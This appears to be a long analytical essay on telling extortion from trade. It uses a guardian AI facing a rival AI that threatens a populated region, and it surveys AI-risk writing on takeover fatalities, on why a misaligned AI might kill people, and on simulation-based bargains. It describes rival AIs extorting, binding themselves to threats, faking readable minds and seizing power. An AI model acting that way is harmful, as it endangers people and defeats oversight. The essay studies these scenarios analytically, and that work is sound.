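| Version | Guardian known to refuse | Guardian known to pay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | −100 | −20 | Trade |
| Hostage | 0 | −20 | Extortion |

When the message arrives, refusing looks equally bad in both versions. They differ only in how the guardian's reputation affects what the rival does beforehand. The discussion under *Implicit extortion* contrasts threats with rain. Owning an umbrella doesn't make it rain, but somebody makes a threat because they expect the target to give in. The rival in the land version is like the rain, because it would act the same way even if it expected the guardian to refuse.

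The table assumes that the rival predicts the guardian's policy correctly. Suppose instead that a rival holding hostages has bound itself to kill them after a refusal, and believes that the guardian will pay with probability *p*. It expects to gain 20*p* and lose 3(1 − *p*), so the threat is worth making whenever *p* is above 3/23, or about 13%. If the rival thinks a guardian that always refuses is 20% likely to pay, it will make the threat and then kill the hostages.

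Perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats work, considers two agents that can read each other's source code. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up. But it is just as plausible that the threatener verifiably commits to the threat, and that the target foresees this and gives in. The essay finds no obvious solution. Being known to refuse helps the guardian only if the rival adapts to the guardian's policy, rather than the guardian adapting to the rival's.

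### Why the supposition covers everybody

The reputation test and the no-payment baseline usually agree. Where they disagree, the baseline classifies better.

The reputation test and the no-payment baseline can disagree when other targets are watching. As *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* explains, an extorter may then want to harm even a known refuser, to frighten the rest. In the hostage version with onlookers, the guardian would lose 100 by being known to refuse and 20 by being known to pay, so the reputation test would classify the demand as a trade. The no-payment baseline assumes that nobody will ever pay, including the onlookers. The rival then has no one to frighten, so the people live and the demand is a threat.

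The tests also disagree when the proposer asks for a lot, as Steiner's and Stevens's did. If the rival in the land version asked for 120 units, the guardian would do better to be known to refuse, so the reputation test would count an offer that asks too much as extortion.

The two can also disagree because a proposal is partly a threat and partly an offer. Suppose the rival wants only the part of the region where 400,000 people live, and the guardian values those lives at 40 units. The rival announces that it will clear the whole region unless it gets 20 units. Refusing would leave the guardian at −100, while the no-payment baseline is −40, so this is a threat. Yet the guardian does better by being known to pay (−20) than by being known to refuse (−40). The rival has combined a real offer, to spare people it would otherwise kill, with a threat against another 600,000 whom it has no reason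 to harm. The guardian's best reply may be to bargain over the 400,000 and refuse to pay for the rest.

### Disputes about the default

*Extortion and trade negotiations* breaks extortion down into steps. The extorter can let the default happen or make a threat. If it makes a threat, the victim can resist or surrender. If the victim resists, the extorter can carry out the threat or back down. "Default" here means the baseline. The sequence is extortion if four things are true:

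- Surrender is the best outcome for the extorter.
- Surrender is worse for the victim than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than backing down, and worse than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default.

The hostage version meets all four conditions, with the default being that the people live and nobody pays.

The land version fails one of the conditions whichever default we choose. If the default is that the people live, the third condition fails, because the rival gains 8 by clearing the region and nothing by backing down. If the default is that the rival clears the region, the second condition fails, because the guardian would much rather lose 20 than 100.

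These conditions take the default as given, but according to the post, real disputes are often about what the default is. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans assumed that there should be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviet Union assumed that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey. Once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default seemed to be nuclear war, and practically nothing could count as extortion compared with that.

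Under the no-payment baseline, the question is whether the Soviet Union would have sent the missiles if it had been certain that the Americans would concede nothing in return. Historians might disagree about the answer, but they would look for it in Soviet intentions, not in rules about what allies may do.

A pay dispute works the same way. The union may treat the company's record of decent pay as the default, while management may treat profitability as the default. Suppose management warns that it will close a plant unless the workers accept lower pay. The warning is a threat if the company would keep the plant open once it learned that the workers would never accept lower pay, and not otherwise.

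In another of the post's examples, one person has water, another has food, and both will die if they fail to agree on a trade. The post asks whether an outcome that neither would ever allow can be a reasonable default. Under the no-payment baseline, it can. If the owner of the water were certain of getting no food, she would presumably keep the water, and both would die. Each is therefore making the other an offer, since the test doesn't require the baseline to be likely.

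The post's last example is the hardest. A photographer sells an adulterous couple the pictures he has taken of them. If they were in the background of a shot he wanted for other reasons, he can say that he is giving something up by withholding it. If he hangs around places where lovers meet in order to collect such fees, he wouldn't have taken the pictures without the money. But suppose that no photographer goes to those places on purpose, and that those who happen to work elsewhere change jobs because they can't make a living. No individual is then scheming to extract a fee, but photographers are there only because of the fees.

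Asking only what this photographer would do if this couple refused would miss that. If nobody ever paid, photographers who worked there would have no advantage over the others. Similarly, a rival AI might sincerely want the land but exist only because its makers kept the kinds of AI that brought in payments and discarded the others.

The post suggests that agreeing on a default matters more than getting it exactly right, because people can adjust once they know it. That seems sensible for a union and an employer that meet every year. The guardian can't rely on such an agreement, because agreeing that everybody lives by default would not stop the rival in the land version from clearing the region.

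### Acting for one's own benefit

*Factors of extortion scenarios* uses an example to show why payoffs alone can't identify extortion. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

Compared with the outcome in which she presses it, paying leaves Bob $9,000 better off and Alice $1,500 better off. It looks like an excellent deal for both, as if they were dividing the gains from a trade. The deal looks bad only when compared with the outcome in which nobody presses anything.

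The essay suggests that the default could be defined as "what you would have done if you were just maximizing your own utility". It then defines trade as a change in both agents' actions that leaves both better off than the default, and extortion as a threat to leave the other agent worse off than the default unless it hands over resources. Alice would not spend $500 to ruin Bob for its own sake, so her threat to do so is extortion. A rival that gains 8 units from cleared land would clear it anyway, so it is trading.

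An extorter that expects to collect is also maximizing its own utility, so the definition has to refer to the proposer's benefit apart from any influence on what the target does. Read this way, it is very close to the no-payment baseline.

The essay points out an awkward result for laws that punish people who fail to help in an emergency. If a purely selfish person would by default walk past, the state is technically extorting help from her by threatening to punish her. The no-payment baseline gives the same answer if the state punishes only to change behaviour, since it would have no reason to prosecute anybody if it were certain that nobody would ever help because of the law. According to the essay, people regard such laws as legitimate because they make the average person better off, whereas extortion makes the average person worse off.

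Police work raises the same problem. A negotiator tells a kidnapper that officers will shoot him if he kills his hostage. The reputation test correctly counts this as a threat, because the kidnapper would be better off if everybody knew that he could not be deterred. Calling it a threat does not mean that the negotiator is doing anything wrong. A guardian that refused to yield to any threat would also defy fair laws, so its refusal policy would need an exception for threats that it is glad somebody can make.

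Some ordinary business practices also include threats by this test. A comment under *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a LessWrong post on whether the idea has any place in decision theory, mentions nineteenth-century railways that put deliberately uncomfortable benches in third class so that passengers would buy second-class tickets. The companies would have had no reason to do this if nobody would pay more for comfort, so passengers who refused to pay for second class were worse off than they would have been in that case. The commenter says that people really dislike such tactics, and wonders whether the dislike is related to their view of blackmail.

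### Regretting that the proposer ever appeared

Suppose a tenant complains to a neighbour about loud music. The neighbour says he plays it loud because he loves it that way, but will turn it down for $10. A different neighbour says he plays it loud so that people will pay him to stop, and that his price is $10. In both cases, the tenant can put up with the noise or pay $10 for silence. But if nobody would ever pay, the first neighbour would still play his music loud and the second would not, so the first is making an offer and the second a threat.

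Another test for extortion is to ask whether the target wishes the proposer had never appeared. It works in easy cases, since customers are glad the baker exists and shopkeepers are not glad about a protection racket. But it gives the wrong answer for the music lover. The tenant would have preferred him to live somewhere else, yet paying him for silence is a fair purchase.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick discusses a very similar pair of neighbours. One plans to put up a hideous structure on his own land, which he has a right to do. Nozick holds that paying him to drop the plan is a productive exchange, even though the person next door might be better off if the builder did not exist, since nobody else would build such a thing. The other neighbour has no desire to build anything and draws up a plan only so that he can be paid to abandon it. Nozick considers this payment unproductive,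 because it only brings relief from something that would not threaten anybody if such payments were impossible. If everybody knew that the exchange could not happen, the buyer would be no worse off.

Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, separates two conditions. The "drop-dead condition", a name Wysocki takes from the economist Murray Rothbard, compares the actual world with one from which the proposer has vanished. The "delegalization condition" compares it with one in which the proposer is still there but such exchanges are impossible. Wysocki argues that every blackmail proposal meets the drop-dead condition, since without a blackmailer there is no proposal and the victim keeps both money and reputation. That condition therefore can't distinguish one kind of blackmail proposal from another.

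The guardian has the same difficulty, since imagining the rival away leaves the people alive in both versions. Only the second comparison separates them.

Wysocki's example of a proposal that meets the delegalization condition is a bluff, in which the blackmailer never meant to reveal the secret. The condition also covers some sincere threats. A rival may fully intend to kill its hostages if refused, perhaps because it has bound itself to do so, but would never have formed that intention if payment had been impossible.

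Wysocki also argues that it makes no moral difference whether an exchange is productive, and that a libertarian state should ban only fraudulent exchanges. This argument is about what the law should permit. The guardian uses the distinction to predict what its refusals will discourage, so the argument is not an objection to that use.

We can also repair the regret test by changing what the target regrets. The tenant is glad to be able to pay the music lover, but would be better off if nobody could pay the other neighbour. A comment under *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* gives another useful variant, in which a target wants to be picked by a trader but wants a threatener to pick somebody else. In the land version, the guardian should want the rival to bring it the proposal, because otherwise the rival would clear the region without asking.

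### Removing the message is not enough

Asking what would have happened without the proposal fails as a test when the harm doesn't depend on a message, although it may seem simpler and works in both versions of the running example.

*Implicit extortion* describes a manipulator who wants $100 from a learning agent each day and attacks it whenever the money fails to arrive. Once this is routine, the manipulator doesn't need to announce anything. In the post's example, an attack costs the manipulator $500 and the agent $150. The agent mostly does what has worked before, but one time in ten it tries refusing. Over ten rounds the manipulator collects $900, spends $500 on a single attack and keeps $400. The agent learns that refusing costs $150 and paying costs $100, so it pays.

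The manipulator makes no proposal here, so an agent that asked what would happen without one would correctly answer that it would be attacked. But if the manipulator were certain that the agent would never pay, it would stop, because it would be spending $500 each time for nothing. According to the post, the agent's mistake is its policy of paying. Paying off a committed extorter typically has the best consequences in the case at hand, but the policy attracts the extortion. The post adds that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which repeats whatever has earned rewards, could hardly learn this by itself, because the losses from being a payer build up more slowly than the agent adjusts its behaviour.

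Removing the message also leaves open why the rival did not send it. The rival may have dropped the whole scheme, in which case the people live, or it may have decided that talking to this guardian was pointless and killed them straight away to impress the next one. These two possibilities give opposite baselines. The no-payment baseline specifies the reason, which is that the rival is certain no payment will ever come.

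The better counterfactual also concerns something the guardian can influence. The rival decides whether to send a message, but the guardian chooses its own policy, which can affect what rivals expect of it. This helps with a puzzle in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*. Once a demand has arrived, the default can no longer happen, so it is unclear why a comparison with it should matter. The post suggests that "blackmail" may just be what it feels like when the mind recommends not cooperating, and not a property of the situation. But a policy also applies to demands that have not yet arrived. If refusing makes such demands rarer, the guardian has a reason to follow the policy even after a demand has arrived.

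### Estimating what the proposer would do

The no-payment baseline is hard to observe, and sometimes even the proposer doesn't know it. Suppose one of two flatmates has always done all the cleaning, and now says she will stop unless the other does half. If she were certain he would never help, she might keep cleaning because she can't stand the mess, which would make her demand a threat. Or she might stop cleaning or move out because she is sick of the unfairness, and then it would not be a threat. She may not know which she would do.

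The supposition also has to be specific. One commenter under *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* proposes that the default is whatever the other player would do if it did not see the target as able to respond to incentives. Others reply that such a target is not well defined, since it might act at random or hand over $1,000 by default. The no-payment baseline changes less, because it keeps the guardian as it is and supposes only that the rival is certain no payment will come.

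This small change leaves the guardian's other abilities in place, and they can affect the answer. If the guardian would reliably destroy 10 units of the rival's equipment in response to any clearing, the rival would gain 8 and lose 10, so the land would no longer be worth taking. The people would then live in the no-payment baseline, and the rival's proposal would be a threat.

The proposer also has a strong incentive to misstate the baseline, since an extorter wants the target to believe that things would have gone badly anyway. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the examples of a negotiator who says he isn't sure he can control his own army when it arrives, and one who says his president is crazy and needs some concession. Each can claim that he isn't threatening anybody. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* describes a similar trick, in which the extorter says that a third party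 is planning the harm and offers to prevent it for a fee.

Ordinary sellers exaggerate too, and buyers check their claims. If the rival claims to want the land, the guardian can check whether the rival has surveyed the region, has equipment on the way, and could build its power plants on empty land for less. Evidence that was expensive to produce is more convincing than a statement, because a rival would gain nothing by spending more than 20 units on a pretence to earn 20, unless it planned to reuse the pretence.

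Instead of only pretending to enjoy clearing regions, a rival might alter itself so that it really did, turning its threats into offers. The commenter who raises this possibility replies that the rival would not have altered itself if it had not expected its targets to respond to incentives. On this view, we should suppose that nobody would pay from a point before the alteration. How far back to start is hard to decide whenever a proposer has helped to create the danger it now offers to remove.

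### When a trade violates rights

The same discussion includes a man who says he will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if the parent pays him $1,000. If he would have rescued the child even if nobody paid, he is making a threat. If he cares nothing for the child and would have walked on, he is making an offer. Under this test, the more decent man is the extorter. That is perverse as a judgment of character, and most people would say that both men owe the child a rescue. But the test is still the right guide for the parent, because if the parent refuses to pay, the first man will rescue the child anyway and the second will let the child drown.

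Nozick would probably not have accepted the test for the land version. The neighbour in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* has a right to build his ugly structure. In a footnote, Nozick considers a racketeer who would enjoy hurting people even if nobody paid him, and who might therefore claim to give something up by refraining. Nozick replies that moral constraints already rule out what the racketeer threatens to do, whether or not he charges for abstaining. The same constraints rule out clearing a region with a million people in it.

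The land version is an offer by the no-payment baseline and a threat by the moral baseline. Learning more about the rival won't resolve this conflict, because the two baselines give different results even when the facts are the same.

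## What a rival AI would do to humans if nobody paid

The guardian needs some idea of what the rival would do if nobody paid before it can use the no-payment baseline. AI risk researchers have argued for years about a larger version of this question, which is whether a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) would kill people once it had the power to.

Nobody can settle by observation what a rival AI would do to humans if nobody paid. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgment that today's systems could not make humanity lose control. The estimates in the debate are guesses based on arguments, and those arguments are more useful to the guardian than the estimates because they describe what a rival could gain from people's deaths.

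### What an AI could gain by killing people

An AI could kill people without hating them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) imagines an AI that is completely indifferent to people and wants resources for something else. It could burn living things for energy to work faster. If it surrounds the Sun with collectors, the Earth freezes, even if the AI never touches a living thing. The Sun holds far more energy than the biosphere, but the AI can take both. Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI alignment, replies in the comments that rapid industrial growth would probably wreck the climate first, and he thinks this matters much more. Either way, the deaths are a by-product, as in the land version.

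Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that an AI might want people out of the way because those who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious competitor. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them well enough to stop them from doing so. The economist Joshua Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, asks why people would threaten an AI that they find so valuable. That is a fair reply to the fear that people will attack the AI, but some of them might still build a competitor for other reasons. A commenter under Soares's post gives a better answer, that several superintelligent police officers for every human would take few resources even compared with keeping the humans fed.

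Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human deaths is a conflict between AIs. Growing a few days faster would gain AIs as a whole almost nothing, but in a war it could win one of them a much larger share of everything. An AI that is still weak might also kill people because it can't be sure of beating them otherwise, or make threats and carry them out to get people to back down. Soares expects less of this, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly.

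Only the killings meant to make people back down belong with the hostage version. The others would happen even if nobody ever gave in.

An AI could also gain by keeping people alive. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models a selfish AI, too strong for any government to punish, that wants the zinc people produce. If it steals everything, people have less reason to produce zinc, so it gets less later. Let *S* be what it gets by stealing everything now, *s* what it gets in each later period after doing so, and *T* what it gets in every period if it taxes people instead. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much it values a gain one period from now, relative to the same gain today. The AI does at least as well by taxing if δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

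Suppose the rival can gain 8 units once by clearing the region, or 1 unit a year from the work of the people who live there. Then *S* is 8, *s* is 0 and *T* is 1, so the rival should keep the people alive if δ is at least 7/8. A rival with a δ of 0.9 would spare them out of self-interest. Demanding 20 units to spare them would therefore be a threat, even though the rival has a use for the land.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But the argument also depends on people's work remaining valuable to the AI. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, under which the AI would do better to leave zinc to people and spend its effort on harder problems. Soares replies, in effect, that a capable AI could rearrange people's atoms into better trading partners, and points out that the number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented. The question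 for the guardian is whether the region's people are worth more to the rival than whatever it would put in their place.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) supposes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people alive would then die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction, and he breaks the expected deaths down by cause. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

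| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% of people in expectation | 15% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people in expectation | 5% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people, or to change them in ways as bad as death | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

The extinction risks add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. That adds roughly another 25 percentage points, bringing the expected death toll to about half of all people.

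These figures depend on whether AIs have a reason to spare people. Greenblatt thinks that AIs with all the power and no such reason would kill everyone, probably through industrial expansion. He gives about an 85% chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives the roughly 70% chance that small motives exist and are enough.

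Some of that motive might come from payment. Greenblatt says the AI might care a little about people, or others who care might pay it to keep people alive. Those others could be aliens it meets later, or parties it never meets but can reason about. His estimate counts people whom somebody's payment would save, so it isn't a no-payment baseline. He doesn't say how much of the 85% comes from each source. If the AI's own concern accounted for only 50 of those 85 percentage points, the chance that small motives suffice without payment would fall from about 70% to 40%.

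Some deaths in his total come from threats that the AI, or somebody who pays the AI, would make only in the hope that someone gives in. Removing those deaths would lower the toll, but he treats threats as an unlikely motive, so this would probably change the toll less than removing the payments would. On his assumptions, the expected toll if nobody paid would probably be more than half.

Other estimates are hard to compare with Greenblatt's. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. That figure allows for the possibility that no AI takes over, which Greenblatt's estimate excludes. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Individual estimates can also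 change, as when one commenter under Soares's post lowered the chance they gave that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people from 50% to about 20%.

Greenblatt says that moderate disagreements about his numbers shouldn't change what most people do, because an AI takeover would be terrible even if everybody survived. But the guardian already faces a rival with power over a region, and whether that rival is making an offer or a threat depends on what it would do to the humans there if nobody paid.

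### How cheap it would be to spare people

A small motive might be enough for an AI to spare people, because it would give up very little by doing so. Greenblatt thinks sparing them would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Keeping people only as computer emulations of their brains might take about a trillionth. Christiano also gives a range of a billionth to a trillionth. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that societies spend far more than that on the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

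The delay matters because some galaxies move out of reach every year as the universe expands. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses three galaxies, or about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. If aliens are expanding towards us, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million. Even at that higher figure, a month's delay would lose less than a billionth of the reachable universe.

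Few of the critics dispute that the share is small, but they question whether that is a reason to give it up. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that leaving a gap in a shell of solar collectors so that sunlight could reach the Earth would reduce a superintelligence's income by about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, a request he expects Arnault to refuse.

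A commenter under Greenblatt's notes similarly objects that one galaxy in a billion is still a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that cares slightly about people might likewise find a better use for every galaxy. Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources, and that even people who mostly want to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. This makes his argument consistent, but the disagreement is now about whether AIs will have that kind of motive, which nobody knows.

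Soares also doubts that an AI's slight interest in people would help those alive now. He compares such an AI to humans who preserve the environment but change it to suit their taste, and thinks it might replace us with an improved copy.

The rival's total wealth matters less to the guardian than it seems. Clearing the land is worth 8 units to the rival whether it owns 100 units or 100 billion. If nobody paid, it would spare the people only if it had some motive of its own worth more than 8 units. But when 8 units is a tiny share of the rival's wealth, a payment could easily be big enough, since somebody with a billionth of that wealth might be able to outbid its interest in the land.

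### Why better decision theory would not make an AI generous

Some people hope that an AI would spare us because of how it makes decisions. Under certain decision theories, an agent chooses as though it were setting a policy that others can predict. Two agents that reason this way can cooperate even if they meet only once and can't enforce a deal. On this view, a superintelligence might leave its makers a few stars in return for creating it.

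Soares argues that this misreads the theories. An agent that follows them still wants as much as possible of whatever it values, and it cooperates only when the other side's behaviour depends on its own. If the other side were a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the agent would take everything, because the rock cooperates no matter what the agent does. People who build an AI without knowing whether it will repay them are in the same position as the rock. The AI exists either way, so it gains nothing by repaying them.

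People could make the AI's release depend on whether it would really keep its word only if they could read its mind well enough to tell. Soares thinks that anybody who could read it that well could probably build a friendly AI instead.

This is a strong argument against expecting gifts, but Greenblatt's case doesn't depend on them. In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt guesses that a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources should be enough to keep it from killing people. He also thinks evolved species may control much of the universe, and that many of them would pay a moderate amount to save others like themselves. Greenblatt's case requires somebody who can pay, and Matolcsi proposes a way for humans to do it.

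### Matolcsi's proposal

Matolcsi imagines that humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe. He wants these future humans to run many simulations, realistic enough to fool a young AI, of societies about to build advanced AI. If an AI takes over a simulated world but binds itself never to harm the people and to let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms the people, or starts testing whether its world is real before it binds itself, it can expect at most a server to run on.

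An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether its world is simulated. Sparing the people means giving up one planet if the world is real and gaining ten if it is one of these simulations. If the AI gives probability *q* to being in such a simulation, sparing people is the better bet when 10*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, so *q* must be above 1/11, or about 9%. The future humans can run more simulations to raise *q*, or offer more planets to lower the threshold.

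In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history splits into branches, and Soares doubts that humans in the branches where things went well could offer a rival AI enough to save us. He thinks our success or failure may already be so nearly settled that successful branches with the same people in them are extremely rare. If they were rarer than about one in 2⁷⁵, or roughly one in 40 billion trillion, their people could not secure a single star for us even by giving up their whole universe. Successful branches that split off much earlier would be more common, but their people would have many other doomed populations to save. Other AIs could also bid for the same planet.

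Greenblatt answers the point about rarity by asking how much difference Soares thinks his own work makes. Suppose the chance of a takeover would be one in 10 billion higher without Soares. A small quantum accident about 35 years ago could have determined whether someone like him was born, so good outcomes must be far more common than one in 2⁷⁵ among branches that split off around then. Soares agrees that 75 lucky quantum events would very likely be enough for a good outcome if they started 50 years ago, but he isn't sure they would be if they started today. Greenblatt concedes that if only one branch in 10 billion survived, it would be hard to provide enough resources for the trade.

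Another commenter notes that a hostile AI could run simulations too, to persuade its younger self that sparing people earns nothing. Matolcsi replies that the reward takes more resources than the simulations, and that people who want to save the Earth would offer more than an AI that only wants more planets. Others doubt that future humans would keep a promise made now, since they would already be safe. Matolcsi says he wants to commit partly because his future self may not feel the danger as strongly.

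Matolcsi's proposal would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. It would reduce the AI's reward with each death, but an AI that could improve its chance of conquering the universe by killing millions would accept the reduction.

### Which payments would be trade

The table applies the no-payment baseline to payments like these.

| Payment | What the AI would do if nobody ever paid | Verdict |
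|---|---|---|
| Future humans reward an AI for not building over the Earth | Build over it | Trade |
| Aliens buy brain scans that the AI made of the people it killed | Kill the people and perhaps not bother with scans | Trade |
| People hand over resources to an AI that kills some of them to frighten the rest | Not carry out those killings | Extortion |
| People pay an AI that lives off their work not to kill them | Keep them alive and go on taxing them | Extortion |
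| Someone who cares about people pays off an enemy who has hired an AI to hurt them | Leave the people alone | Extortion |

Soares himself raises the possibility that an AI would sell brain scans of humans to aliens, but he doesn't present it as reassuring. The trade would be between the AI and the aliens, and the people scanned would have no part in it.

Matolcsi's payment is trade only when the AI has a use for the Earth. An AI that has no use for the Earth but knows about the payment has a reason to pretend otherwise. The payment could also make a takeover more attractive, because an AI can earn it only by taking over and then sparing people. Matolcsi recognises this danger in a variant of the proposal for AIs that mainly want to survive, and adds that an AI that chooses not to scheme should get at least as much as one that seizes power and hands it back.

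The proposal must also not be a threat against the AI. Soares considers a plan where surviving humans create many copies of a hostile AI and make them suffer unless it cooperated. He calls this a threat, because the humans would spend resources only to change the AI's behaviour, and he expects the AI to ignore it. Matolcsi rejects such plans too, mainly on moral grounds. He wants every simulated AI to end up glad that it exists, even if it refuses the deal. If the humans were certain that no AI would ever accept, they wouldn't run the simulations, and the simulated AI would never exist. Refusing and still getting a comfortable server is hardly worse than that, so his proposal is an offer.

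People can also put pressure on an AI without making a threat. In Thompson's bleakest case, a very strong AI has only one chance to take what people have. People respond by producing only enough to live on, and the AI, if it is patient enough, pays in advance for more. Thompson describes this as holding future production hostage. But if the AI were certain never to pay, people would still produce only what they needed, since it would steal any surplus. So by the no-payment baseline, they are offering to work for pay.

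### Evidence about the rival's motives

General estimates can give the guardian only a starting point. To find out which version of the case it faces, the guardian has to look at the rival's past conduct, what the rival would lose by killing people, and whether the deaths would serve any purpose besides pressure.

The most useful evidence is what the rival did where nobody would have paid. Suppose the guardian thinks the land and hostage versions equally likely, then learns that the rival recently built over an empty region that no one cared about. If a rival that wants land would have done this 60% of the time, and one that only takes hostages 10% of the time, the odds become six to one in favour of the land version, a probability of about 86%. A rival that has never used any land, and is interested only in regions somebody wants to protect, looks much more like an extorter. Killings that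 followed earlier refusals are weaker evidence, because either kind of rival might have carried them out.

Empty land nearby is a sign of pretence only if the rival needs a single site. Soares's indifferent AI would take both the empty plain and the inhabited region. The guardian therefore needs to know whether the rival's goals have a limit. A rival that wants enough power to run a fixed number of machines may have no use for a second site, but one that wants as many machines as possible will always have a use for another.

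What the rival would give up by killing people is easier to check. The guardian should count energy, equipment, and anything the rival gets from people while they are alive, such as Thompson's tax. It should also ask whether the rival is in a hurry. If sparing people usually means only a short delay, a rival that says it can't wait should be able to name a competitor. Christiano's war between AIs would be a good reason to hurry, and the guardian may itself be the competitor.

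To judge whether the deaths serve a goal other than leverage, the guardian can ask whether the rival would gain as much from them if the guardian never found out. A rival that wants land would, but one that wants leverage gains only if the guardian knows. The rival's plans are likely to show which it wants. If it proposes to kill a thousand people an hour until the guardian gives in, the timing is meant to frighten the guardian. If it were clearing land to build on, people would die as construction reached them.

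A rival may say instead that it fears the people will build a competing AI. If so, it should want something that reduces the danger, such as inspections or control over their computers. If it accepts 20 units to leave the people alone and unwatched, removing the danger is worth at most 20 units to it, and possibly nothing.

A clever rival will know about these checks. Soares argues that when AIs ask people to trust them, one that would keep its word has a reason to make its mind easy to read, but one that would break its word has an even stronger reason to fake this. The hardest evidence to fake is probably what the rival did before it knew that the guardian existed, when it had nobody to impress. Even that may mislead if the rival expected someone like the guardian.

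## When the proposer created the danger it offers to remove

A rival that expects the guardian to check whether it is bluffing can make the danger real before it sends any message. Even if the guardian then investigates carefully, it will find that the people are going to die unless somebody meets the rival's demand.

In the move-in version of the example, the rival is based elsewhere and must spend 10 units to move its machines into the region. Once there, it can gain 8 units by clearing the land, as in the land version. If it were certain that nobody would ever pay, it would stay away, because moving in and clearing the land would lose it 2 units. But it expects to get 20 units from the guardian, so it moves in and sends the usual proposal. The table's baseline is the rival staying away.

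| What happens | Guardian | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays away | 0 | 0 |
| Rival moves in, guardian pays, people live | −20 | +10 |
| Rival moves in, guardian refuses, people die | −100 | −2 |
| Rival moves in, guardian refuses, people live | 0 | −10 |

By the time the message arrives, the rival has spent its 10 units and can't get them back. After a refusal, it does better by clearing the land (−2) than by leaving the people alone (−10). Judged from this point, the proposal is an offer, because the rival would clear the land even if it were certain that nobody would pay. But if it had been certain of that before the move, it would never have come, so judged from then the proposal is a threat.

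The move also makes the rival easier to believe than in the hostage version, because it has already spent 10 on creating the danger and will want to carry it out. The rival risks little, since it loses only 2 if the guardian refuses. If it thinks the guardian will pay with probability *p*, it expects to gain 20*p* + 8(1 − *p*) − 10, which is positive whenever *p* is above 1/6.

A rival that moves in may want the land itself rather than payment for removing the danger. If it had to spend only 6 units to move, it would come for the land alone, and the case would be the same as the land version except for the longer journey. Suppose instead that it spent 10 units because it thought the land was worth 15, then found that it was worth only 8. Its payoffs are now the same as in the table, but it would have come without any hope of payment, so its proposal is an offer at either date. The guardian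 therefore has to find out what the rival expected when it set off.

### Other ways to change the baseline first

Zimmerman's factory owner also creates the danger he offers to remove. He kidnaps a man and then offers him a job as the alternative to starving. A rival can create such a danger in less obvious ways.

A proposer can get around the no-payment baseline by making the harm routine. Suppose a rival kills people every month in the hope of being paid to stop. As long as it does so at a loss, the baseline classifies its proposal to stop as a threat, because it would not continue without the prospect of payment. But suppose that after a year the rival has found a use for the empty regions, and clearing another one now gains it 1 unit. It would now continue without payment, so the baseline classifies the same proposal as an offer, even though the rival would never have started without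 the hope of payment.

A rival can also bind itself. *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, a set of university lecture notes, lists several ways to make a commitment credible, including burning bridges, delegating the decision and raising the penalty for backing down. Suppose the rival in the hostage version announces its threat to other AIs, and would lose 5 units through damage to its reputation if it backed down. It would lose only 3 by killing the people, so it will now go ahead even if it's certain that the guardian won't give in. The rival might instead hand the decision to an automatic system that it can't switch off, then truthfully tell the guardian that it no longer controls what happens. In both cases, the proposal is an offer if we start from just after the rival binds itself, and a threat if we start from just before.

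The rival could instead build a successor that really wants the land. The successor may never have thought about payment before it met the guardian, so its proposal counts as an offer when judged from any point since it was built. The guardian has to judge the proposal from before the rival decided to build the successor. If the rival would not have built it without hoping for payments, the danger is as artificial as in the move-in version. The rival's motive is hard to prove, but the guardian can at least ask who benefits from the 20 units. The rival gains nothing if the successor keeps them for goals the rival doesn't share.

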